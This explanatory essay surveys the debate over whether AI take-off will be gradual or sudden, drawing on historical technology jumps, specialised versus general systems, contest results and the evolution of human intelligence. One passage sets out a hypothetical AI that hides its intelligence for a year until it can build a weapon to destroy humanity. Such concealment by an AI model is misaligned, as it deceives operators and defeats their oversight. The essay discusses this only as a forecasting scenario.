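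Yudkowsky replies that this assumes what Christiano needs to prove, because half the money buys something nearly as useful only if there is no threshold in the technology, in the system's thinking, or in what the world lets it do. He grants that somebody might make a lot of money selling, for example, a superhuman translator for six months before the end, but he thinks this would change nothing, because the more dangerous system would still follow. So profits could rise gradually without making the last step safe.

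A related argument for a sudden change is that by the time a developer finishes training a model, it already has the hardware to run many copies, because training takes far more computation than running a copy. For example, a company that trains a model on 100,000 chips and needs ten chips per copy could run 10,000 copies on the day training ends.

AI Impacts answers that almost every product, especially software, takes much less effort to reproduce than to develop. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse one. Similarly, the 10,000 copies of the new model would replace 10,000 copies of the previous one. Copying only enlarges a jump that already exists. This answer holds only if the previous model was nearly as good. If the new model can do independent research and the old one couldn't, the company gains 10,000 researchers in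 a day.

### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano's first claim is about how technology usually develops, so it can be tested against history. AI Impacts collected 21 case studies of possible jumps, covering 38 trends, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It called a jump moderate if it was worth ten to a hundred years, and large if it was worth more. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

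Estimating how many years early an advance came takes some judgement, because the result depends on the shape of the trend. Suppose a record stands at 100 units and a new device raises it to 800. The device is 70 years early if the record had been rising by ten units a year, but only about 22 years early if it had been rising by 10% a year.

In the completed study, AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress on the earlier trend, 39 of them large. They came from 63 events, and many were doubtful. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, which *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) defines as clearly contributing more than another century of progress on the earlier trend would have.

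Three of the ten events were simply very big structures: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. Four involved crossing the Atlantic: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile. The others were the Paris Gun (a German First World War cannon), nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than earlier materials. AI Impacts also examined the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but it isn't among the ten.

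Many of the jumps were in features that nobody was trying very hard to improve for their own sake. The Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres into the air, six times the previous record for any man-made object, yet it achieved little as a weapon. The *Great Eastern* was by far the largest ship of its time and lost money carrying passengers. These cases are less of a problem for Christiano, because he expects steady progress in whatever people are paying for, which for AI companies is usefulness.

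Other jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had improved fairly gradually for years before 1919, but none could carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first that could was much faster than any ship, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped. This is a better model for a sudden take-off than the Paris Gun, because crossing an ocean quickly is valuable.

AI Impacts reports that 32% of the 38 trends it studied had at least one large, robust discontinuity. But the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so this isn't the rate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reviews 50 technologies and finds a big discontinuity in 12 of them, or 24%. If a third of those passed a stricter test like AI Impacts', the rate would be 8%.

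These rates cover the whole history of each technology. If a hard take-off depends on a jump, the jump has to happen at around human level, which is less likely than a jump at some time over several decades or centuries. The base rate therefore favours Christiano's view, though an exception is still quite possible.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look smaller in a field that moves quickly. OpenAI released GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, in 2019, and GPT-4 in 2023. If a single advance had covered that whole distance, it would have counted as only four years of progress, well short of even a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. So even if jumps of a hundred years are rare, a five-year jump in AI could cause a great deal of trouble.

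### When the weaker version doesn't matter

Nuclear weapons are the exception to gradual progress that Christiano takes most seriously. Their energy per kilogram was thousands of years ahead of the trend, and no slightly worse atomic bomb had come first. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, however, it isn't clear that they provided more explosive power per dollar. In March 1945 about 300 American bombers had already destroyed a large part of Tokyo in one night, so the cost of destroying a city changed much less abruptly than the weight of the bombs needed.

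Physicists also had good reason to expect a jump before anyone built the bomb, because they knew that nuclear reactions release millions of times as much energy per atom as chemical ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that nothing about AI seems comparable to such completely new physics. The bomb shows that Christiano's premises can fail, but not that they do for machine learning.

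Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version usually exists, but his main objection is that it doesn't have to matter. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists assembled in Chicago in 1942. He says that an hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, there was an almost identical pile that couldn't.

Suppose a nuclear pile contains 1,000 free neutrons, and each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last. After 10,000 generations there are none left, and the reaction has stopped. If the multiplier is 1.001 instead, only 0.2% higher, the pile works as a reactor and contains about 22 million neutrons after the same number of generations.

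This objection challenges the claim that a slightly worse system has almost as large an effect. But AI may not have a tipping point like that of a nuclear chain reaction. Alexander points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of neutrons disappearing. A system that makes itself slightly better stays slightly better, even if the next improvement takes longer to find. This makes a sharp boundary between systems that stop improving and systems that improve explosively less likely, though still possible.

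Yudkowsky also gives examples from business. No earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's present market value, and no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker than the reactor because they measure success against rivals. Other shops sold much the same books online before Amazon did, and Amazon won most of the market without being enormously better at the start.

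They do suggest that one AI developer could win nearly everything with only a small technical lead. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) thinks somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she considers it less likely. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes gradual progress will keep power spread out, but it isn't evidence of a jump in the technology.

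Yudkowsky also expects governments to hold back most useful applications of AI, which would limit its visible effect on the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, but spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little to the economy. In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. Christiano finds it improbable that *every* country would hold back these applications, given how much AI could do for factories, solar panels and robots.

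Regulation limits Christiano's conclusion but doesn't refute it. The slightly worse system still comes first and is almost as capable, but its effects don't show up in the economy. This resembles the case in *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, where economic output changes abruptly despite gradual progress. People waiting for rapid economic growth as a warning wouldn't see it.

Deception might also hide the weaker system's abilities. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to conceal 95% of what it is doing would expect its operators to catch it and so would do nothing suspicious, while an AI able to conceal everything would act. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year. This requires an AI that wants to do harm and is good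 at hiding it, but with such an AI, a smooth rise in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour.

### Smooth averages and narrow tasks

A measure of progress can be smooth while the abilities that people care about appear suddenly. Alexander reports an argument about this between Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, and the writer Gwern Branwen. Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts English text. Branwen answered that nobody could tell from the score what the models would be able to do. He said that a slightly better score had separated a useful system from a toy, and that nobody had known in advance at what score this would happen.

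Yudkowsky thought the smooth trend was nearly worthless as a forecast, because even as the world ended, somebody could find a line on a graph that had risen steadily. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict gradual change in things that matter more, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and that Yudkowsky should suggest better measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. They found it hard to agree on a test because both expected roughly steady progress until shortly before the end.

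Branwen's point weakens the argument from scaling laws to gradual effects, but Christiano can still argue that sudden gains average out. One model might suddenly become able to translate Welsh, and another to find a certain kind of software bug. If thousands of abilities appear at different times, the total value of AI rises fairly smoothly even though each ability arrives abruptly.

Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* uses an example to explain why the world economy grows smoothly. If one of 100 equally important parts of an economy suddenly becomes ten times as large, total output rises by only 9%. The essay also notes that aircraft improved very abruptly, while neither the world economy nor the capabilities of computers have ever jumped so sharply.

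But designing better AI might be one of the 100 parts. It is a fairly narrow task compared with everything people do, so progress on it could come in bursts that barely show in the economy as a whole. The bursts would matter far more than one would expect from their 9%, because better AI design improves many of the other parts. This makes the smoothness of the world economy poor evidence about the task that matters most for take-off, though it doesn't refute the claim that worse versions come first.

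The more separate tasks AI research involves, the less sudden its progress would be. Researchers have to think of ideas, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and obtain enough chips. If an AI suddenly became brilliant at writing code, the experiments would still take as long as before. Christiano allows for this by measuring the output of the whole research effort, including its bottlenecks, so an AI that doubled the speed of coding would not count as doubling the speed of progress.

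### Smooth in effort, not in time

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (lead author Rohin Shah) assumes that general capabilities won't make large sudden jumps if developers increase compute, data and research effort gradually. This assumption is called approximate continuity. The paper doesn't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI might speed up AI research.

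Progress could be continuous on DeepMind's measure and still be a hard take-off. Suppose each doubling of research effort improves AI by one step, and a laboratory doubles its effort every year. It gains one step a year. If it then puts AI systems to work as researchers and its effort begins to double every two weeks, it gains 26 steps a year. Progress is still continuous on DeepMind's measure because each step is the same size as before and still takes one doubling of effort.

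Approximate continuity is still useful to safety researchers. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, they can test their methods on the current one and expect most of the results to apply to the next. But small steps can still come quickly. If the next system arrives in two weeks, researchers have only two weeks for testing, unless the developer deliberately slows down.

Christiano expects that when AI overtakes people at improving AI, it will need roughly a year, rather than weeks, to make AI twice as useful. Human researchers take something like a year to do this, and he expects AI to be about as fast as they are when it overtakes them. If it were already much faster, it would have overtaken them earlier.

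Progress would then accelerate. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano describes successive doublings that take twelve months, six months, three months and so on. In theory the infinite series takes only 24 months, though physical limits would eventually end it. The first two doublings take 18 of those months, and all the rest take six.

Whether this counts as a hard take-off therefore depends on when AI reaches human level. If that happens at the start of the series, the rise takes up to two years, which is too slow. If AI is still worse than people at many things until the third doubling, the rest of the rise takes at most six months, which is at least close to a hard take-off. Christiano's argument for continuity doesn't settle which would happen.

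He also describes a case in which he would expect a hard take-off. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, its ability to help could keep growing while it went unused. If they then started using it, research would speed up very abruptly. A law or a company policy could create this situation without any jump in the underlying technology.

*Foom and doom 1* argues that a slow, smooth take-off requires at least one bottleneck that takes a correspondingly long time to remove. It isn't enough to say that each ingredient, if plentiful, would leave progress limited by another, because that can't be true of all of them. For machine learning, the obvious candidate for such a bottleneck is computing power, because chip factories take years to build. But a system that found much better ways to use existing chips could improve without waiting for new factories.

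## Could many specialised systems hold their own against a general one?

One argument for a gradual take-off is Christiano's expectation that the first very capable general system will follow a slightly worse one. Another is that by the time anyone builds a general system, people may already have excellent specialised software for designing drugs, writing code and finding security holes. The new system would have to outdo people who use all of it, which is much harder than outdoing people without it.

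Suppose an unaided person scores 1 on some measure of useful work, a person with specialised tools scores 8, and the first general system scores 10. The general system is ten times as good as the unaided person, but only 1.25 times as good as the tool-using people it would compete with.

That lead stays small if the general system works without the tools, or if they only duplicate abilities it already has, because it still scores 10. If it can use them and they multiply its output by eight, as they do for people, it scores 80 and is ten times ahead again.

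### Hanson's many parts

Hanson defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. In his view, a brain contains many useful modules that evolution has refined, and most tasks need many of them at once. Software also combines modules. A system that does a wide range of tasks well probably needs thousands of good ones, so there is no single place to improve it. A small project could get far ahead only by improving thousands of parts faster than all the other companies in the world, which sell their improvements to one another. Hanson compares this to a blacksmith in the year 1000 building an entire industry by himself.

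In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that most of the value in tools comes from fairly specific ones, and he expects the same of intelligence. As one example, he doubts that researchers could reproduce everything an insect does, even with enough computing power, because an insect does many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

He draws his evidence that progress comes in small steps from other kinds of innovation. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, and the most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of its citations. He accepts that AlphaGo was a lump, but thinks it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he says the main reason to expect one AI project to race ahead is unusually lumpy progress, since a team that found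 a big lump could leave the others behind.

Large language models pose a problem for this view because developers train one network on an enormous range of text, and it learns to translate, write programs and answer legal questions without anyone building a module for each. Hanson could fairly reply that the network still contains modules, which training created. But his argument for gradual progress depends on people improving the modules separately. If one training run improves thousands of them together, a single project can make progress on very many tasks within months.

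### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how the world could have general intelligence without a general system, which Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. Rohin Shah's summary explains that each service is an AI system with a particular task and with limits, or "bounds", on its results, resources and time.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only turns one text into another. It doesn't need to make long-term plans. It doesn't even need to be able to learn, since its developers can train an improved version elsewhere and release it.

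Developing a new service is also a task, so other services can do it. Some would interpret a client's request and suggest designs, while others would build the new service, test it and monitor it in use. If this works for any task, the services together are as capable as a general intelligence, even though none of them is on its own.

Comprehensive AI Services is compatible with a fast take-off. Drexler thinks automated research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that basic research could move fast with little human guidance. He claims that no self-improving agent has to drive the process. By the time somebody could build such an agent, others would already have services with the same abilities, including security services to contain it. Technology might therefore advance very quickly without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

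In the discussion under Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asks why the defenders would have time to prepare, since somebody could join the services together into a general agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Dai guesses that Drexler would say a general agent, unlike the services, needs conceptual breakthroughs. Shah has a similar intuition, partly because machine learning seemed to him very good at learning tasks and very bad at explicit reasoning. That was reasonable when he wrote it, but language models have since become much better at explicit reasoning, as their results in mathematics and programming contests show.

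### One model for many tasks

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that the report missed the importance of foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks with little extra work.

The essay compares two ways to automate an economy. In the first, developers spend $1 trillion training a new model from scratch for each task. In the second, they spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but 100 tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and only about $1.1 trillion with the general model. Companies that had to start from scratch would automate one task after another, beginning with the most profitable. With a general model, they could go quickly from automating almost nothing to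 almost everything, which is the kind of lump Hanson doesn't expect.

The real process is less abrupt, because generality comes in degrees. GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. The essay guesses that training compute has to grow by five to ten orders of magnitude to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything people do. If it is five, its author expects a take-off that is fast by Christiano's economic test, though not much like foom.

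At the recent growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year, an increase of five factors of ten would take nearly eight years, and an increase of ten factors of ten would take about fifteen. Better algorithms would shorten this. Even so, transfer between tasks is a better explanation of why many jobs might become automatable at around the same time than of a rise from human level to far beyond it within weeks.

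Transfer also makes it less plausible that a thousand narrow networks would beat one general system with the same total data and compute. Each narrow network would get a thousandth of the compute, and by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a language model trained with that much less compute has a loss about 41% higher. A narrow task may be easier than predicting every kind of text, so a specialist could make up the difference, but only if it gains more from focusing on one task than it loses by training separately. A chess network clearly can, but a network for contract law probably can't, because contracts cover everything from ships to software.

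Specialised systems have a better chance of competing on running costs. A company that has adapted a general model to one task will want to compress it as much as it can without losing too much quality. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that translation needs far less computation than running a company, so a cheap specialised system makes sense for translation but may not for a chief executive's work. But most specialised systems would be adapted from a few general models, so whoever builds a better general model could soon improve many specialised ones.

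In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler looks back at his earlier report. He thinks its abstract model fits reality quite well, although language models are very different from anything he had anticipated. Companies sell AI as a service, and they run enormous numbers of separate copies instead of one giant mind. But the objection to hard take-off also requires the specialised services to keep up with the general models that many of them now come from.

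### Putting the parts together

Even excellent specialised systems have to work together. Shah thinks the lesson of deep learning is that a network trained on a whole task, from input to final result, does better than a structure that people have designed. So although he expects specialised services to arrive first, he expects a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody can build one.

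That lesson supports general *methods* more clearly than general *systems*. A commenter in the forum discussion *EY seems to have interpreted AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence* agrees that a system with a broad understanding of the world would be worse at surgery than one specialised for it. But Google Translate's method became more general when it moved from programs that analysed grammar to neural networks trained on the whole translation task, even though the system still only translated.

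Richard Ngo makes a stronger objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He can't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. Ngo allows that an AI could have separate parts, but he thinks their jobs and connections would probably work better if they were learned than if people had to specify or understand them.

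He also points out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If hundreds of services all need to follow instructions, remember facts and notice mistakes, it is more efficient to build those abilities once.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* treats this as a familiar question about companies. A firm does better to make a part itself than to buy it from another firm when the part needs close coordination with its other work or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars no longer share Marx and Engels's expectation that a few giant monopolies would take over the economy. Hanson complains that Drexler's critics ignore this history. He also thinks they exaggerate when they conclude from today's machine learning that much larger systems will have little internal structure.

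The comparison with companies has a weakness. Firms buy from specialists partly because one person can learn only so much, and a lawyer who retrains as a chemist loses years of practice. A large model can learn law and chemistry together, and its owner can copy both skills at almost no cost. Dividing up the work still has advantages for AI systems, but some of the main ones are smaller than they are for firms.

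Long projects are the hardest case for separate services because a person or an AI has to break the goal into tasks, notice when the plan is failing and change it. Ngo argues that an AI overseer able to combine services for any purpose would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods, making it much like a general agent. Drexler could propose building the overseer from bounded services too, but then something would have to divide the overseer's work among them.

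People could do the overseeing instead. Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report and imagined people dividing the search for a cancer cure into smaller goals and checking each one. McCluskey guessed that this might take hours or months longer than having one agent do everything. A delay of a few hours would hardly matter, but a few months would be longer than many hard take-offs.

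### From tools to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that people won't keep overseeing AI systems. Holden Karnofsky had proposed "tool AI" as a safer kind of general system. In his description, a tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve something, and they differ only in the next step, when a tool shows the answer to a person and an agent carries it out.

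Branwen's economic argument is that human supervisors delay decisions. Suppose a trading program and its human supervisor each account for half the time a decision takes. However fast the program becomes, decisions can never be more than twice as fast until the company removes the supervisor. As tools improve, the person becomes the main cause of delay, and the company is more tempted to remove them.

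The person may also eventually stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play together in teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because their opponents' human players made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Later, the human players mostly just prepared openings.

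Branwen also argues that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A system learns more from the same resources if it can choose which examples to study, run experiments, look things up or spend longer on hard questions. He concludes that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose just to answer questions.

This conclusion is right in principle, but, as Branwen accepts, an agent needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Large language models also acquired most of their knowledge in a tool-like way, by predicting a fixed collection of text they didn't choose. Developers then trained them by trial and error to reason and use software, and connected them to the internet, much as Branwen would have predicted. Separate tools may last longer in medicine, where regulators can require a doctor to make the decision, than in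 trading, where slow decisions lose money.

### Programming contests

Contests allow fairly direct comparisons between specialised and general designs. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each.

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi. *OpenAI's o1 Competing on IOI* (El-Kishky, 2024) describes it as a variant of o1 specially trained for competitive programming. Engineers also designed a strategy by hand for using the model. *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* (Saengja) explains that o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Other software then grouped and ranked these programs and chose which to submit. With 50 submissions for each problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile.

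OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, which used a hand-built strategy, with a later model, o3, on the same problems. Without a hand-built strategy, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, while o1-ioi scored 362.14 when allowed 10,000. The gold-medal line was about 360. In training, o3 had learned part of such a strategy on its own. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

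The comparison isn't entirely fair to o1-ioi, because OpenAI tested o3 after the contest and o3's training included more recent data. The result shows that a better model could more than make up for the lack of a hand-built strategy. It doesn't show that such strategies are useless, since o3 might have done even better with one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* reports that in 2025 OpenAI entered the contest with a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specially for it. They had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the human contestants. The best of these models had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it without modification.

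Other developers continued to specialise. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, got a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems from gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from each in turn. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that writes 40 programs in each round, for up to 50 rounds on each part of a problem, using the judge's earlier verdicts. It scored 439.28 on the 2025 problems, enough for gold, with at most 2,000 attempts, and could reach 507.66 with 5,000. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines specialised training with repeated correction of the model's answers, and tests the result on the 2025 and 2026 contests.

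Specialised methods like these let a weaker model match a stronger one that has less help, but they need many more attempts. They also start from broad language models. AlphaCode, which DeepMind trained almost entirely on code, only reached about the middle of the field in online programming contests in 2022. It was much older than those models and used far less compute, so its result doesn't show how narrow and general systems compare when given equal resources, but it doesn't support the case for narrow systems either.

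### The Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, a hybrid system from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One part, AlphaProof, had practised on millions of problems that another model had translated into a formal language. The other, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a symbolic program to work out what followed from them. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things.

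The version of Gemini that scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad solved five problems, as did an experimental OpenAI model. DeepMind had made Gemini somewhat specialised by giving it extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about how to approach the problems, but Gemini didn't need a separate system for geometry.

Specialised systems improved that year too. Shortly after the contest, the start-up Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had also solved five of the six problems, with proofs that a computer could check. Aristotle is another hybrid, since it relies partly on a language model that reasons in English. General models had overtaken the specialised systems of 2024 within a year, but they were not ahead of the newest ones.

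One would expect specialised systems to do best on short problems with definite answers, because developers can generate endless practice problems and score the answers automatically. The specialised systems quickly lost their lead even on these problems, which counts heavily against the idea that they would stay ahead of a general system everywhere.

### Where specialised models still lead

Specialised networks have a firmer lead when the data isn't text and people want one precise kind of prediction. AlphaFold and its successors learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on the positions of atoms in known ones. In 2025 researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a protein will bind to a possible drug. Biologists who need a protein's structure use networks like these, though a chatbot can explain what the protein does.

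Weather forecasting also suits a specialised system. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning forecast alongside its physics-based one. The centre found that the new system, trained on decades of weather records, was up to 20% better on some measures. Learning to predict text would be a very indirect way to learn to forecast weather.

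In chess, a specialised system has been far stronger than general ones. Google held a chess tournament for general language models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, thought the winner, o3, played like a weak club player. The free program Stockfish is far stronger than any human. General models have improved since then, but their developers have little reason to make them play as well as Stockfish, because a model that can use a computer can run it.

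### When the general system has the tools

Researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub showed in 2025 how a general model can use specialised ones in science. They built a "virtual lab" of language-model agents and asked it to design small antibodies against new variants of the coronavirus. A human researcher set the overall direction. The agents chose three specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and combined them into a procedure that produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests, two of these bound better to recent variants.

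A biologist and an agent get the same structures from AlphaFold, so the agent's lead depends on the rest of the project. Suppose a team spends 100 days on a drug project: 10 running specialised software, 40 planning and interpreting results, and 50 in the laboratory. An agent that plans and interprets ten times as fast finishes in 64 days, about 1.6 times as fast as the team.

Without the laboratory work, the team needs 50 days and the agent needs 14, so the agent is about 3.6 times as fast. But if running the software takes 45 of the team's 50 days, the agent still needs 45.5 days and saves only 4.5.

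The objection is therefore convincing for tasks such as weather forecasting, where specialised software does nearly all the work and has plenty of data to learn from. It is weak for running a company, a research programme or a military campaign, where most of the work is deciding what to do next and combining the results. Restricting access to the tools would help their owners somewhat, since a private database or a secret design program keeps its value if the general system can't use it. But most companies make specialised software to sell it.

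People who face a new general system will also have the previous one. If a person with the previous system and all the same tools scores 9, and the new system with those tools scores 10, the new system's lead is small. This is because, as Christiano argues, the predecessor is only slightly worse, and the specialised tools have little to do with it. The lead could still be large if the new system can do something important that no earlier general system could do at all.

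## Does general intelligence have a threshold that makes a sudden jump likely?

A new general system could be far more capable than the previous one if a small improvement carried it past a threshold. Large jumps are rare in technology, so anyone who expects one here has to explain why intelligence would be different. People have looked for an explanation in human evolution, a program that taught itself to play Go, the nature of intelligence, and the abilities that language models gain as they get larger.

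### Humans and other apes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument from evolution in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra engineering module that explains how they got to the Moon. The main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, a size they reached gradually. So a little more of the same thing had a vast effect, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the same could probably happen with AI.

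In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits this is a great simplification. Even if he's right, this shows only that intelligence didn't become steeply harder to improve, which is a weaker claim than that it has a threshold.

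AI developers have already enlarged their models by much more than the factor of four that separates a chimpanzee's brain from a human's. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion. That is 1,200 times as many, or more than five fourfold increases in a row. The models became far more useful, but no single enlargement had an effect like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

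A threshold could still lie ahead, since a parameter isn't equivalent to a piece of brain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how far away it is. They concede that language, which may have transformed our ancestors' lives, might not do the same for AI systems that have had some knowledge of it from the start. They suggest the missing piece could instead be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. That version of the argument depends on an advance nobody has made yet, whereas the version about brain size applies to models companies are building now.

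Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at designing technology would have had little use for it, so evolution could go millions of years without making a simple change that would have greatly improved this ability. When circumstances changed and the ability became useful, it improved quickly. AI developers want useful systems all along, so they probably wouldn't leave such an easy improvement unmade. AI Impacts adds that breeding animals for human-like success could probably have produced one with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat less capable.

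Rohin Shah compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity. She learns it much faster than a beginner would, so a graph of her ability shows a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics, which is what she was working on.

Yudkowsky doesn't think this explains enough. Nobody bred humans to build nuclear power stations either, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans can do it. Natural selection made relatively few genetic changes between the apes and us, so some small set of changes must bring ability in many fields at once. This is a good argument that such changes exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will reach them without first building useful intermediate systems. Yudkowsky also accepts that the usual way of training neural networks may be somewhat more gradual than evolution was.

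### How much was culture?

People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, so a larger brain can't fully explain the Moon landing. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success less to superior individual intelligence than to superior group intelligence, thanks to innovations such as language. These innovations let each generation start from what the last one knew.

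If culture made most of the difference, large language models can't repeat the jump, because they have already learned from much of what people have written.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the analogy for a similar reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden rise in an AI's capabilities that its training didn't directly build in. People who expect one say that evolution slowly built brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could, and that training might likewise produce something that learns faster than training does. Pope answers that almost everything an animal learned died with it until culture let people pass knowledge on. Ordinary training already stores what a model learns in its parameters, so it has no such loss to eliminate. But today's models lose most of what they work out while doing a job unless someone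 saves it, so a smaller gain of this kind may still come.

It's hard to establish what culture did because, as *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out, human genes have been evolving alongside it for about ten thousand generations. For example, human children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but this could be a result of the change in our ancestors' way of life rather than its cause. Modern human traits are therefore poor evidence about whether there was a threshold or where it was.

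### What the analogy needs

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo examined whether Christiano's reply holds for neural networks. He thinks this depends on whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI researchers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more capable. He gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If both have to be true and they are independent, the reply has a 15% chance of holding. Ngo called his numbers very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off.

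Ngo considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture, and estimates the probability that each is the main one. Culture may not be much use to a species that is less intelligent or less sociable than humans (40%). Evolution may not have selected for it directly (45%), because language is useful to a speaker only if there is a listener who can trust the speaker. Or culture may be too complex for such species to acquire (15%).

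If the first reason is right, there was a threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt, on average. At 95% it comes on the twentieth, and at 99% on the hundredth. A modest improvement in copying therefore lets a skill last far longer, which gives people more time to improve it. But this applies to each skill separately. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a boat, so the total number of skills that survive could still rise smoothly.

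Ngo's second question is about machine learning itself, and he gives several reasons to expect oversights. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised a simple kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They also don't design the details of a network, because training sets the parameters, and they have only a limited understanding of what the network is doing, so they could easily miss an important idea.

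Developers may also be unable to train for exactly what they want. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, which is easy to measure, and hoped that other abilities would follow. Similarly, evolution selected for survival and produced scientists as a by-product. This is probably the best reason to apply the analogy to current machine learning, because it doesn't depend on an undiscovered insight. But Shah objects that even if researchers miss some simple improvements, progress will be gradual as long as they keep judging their systems by how useful they are, which evolution never did.

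### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human examples, and the old argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain how the program worked in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first learned to imitate expert players, while AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and played at random.

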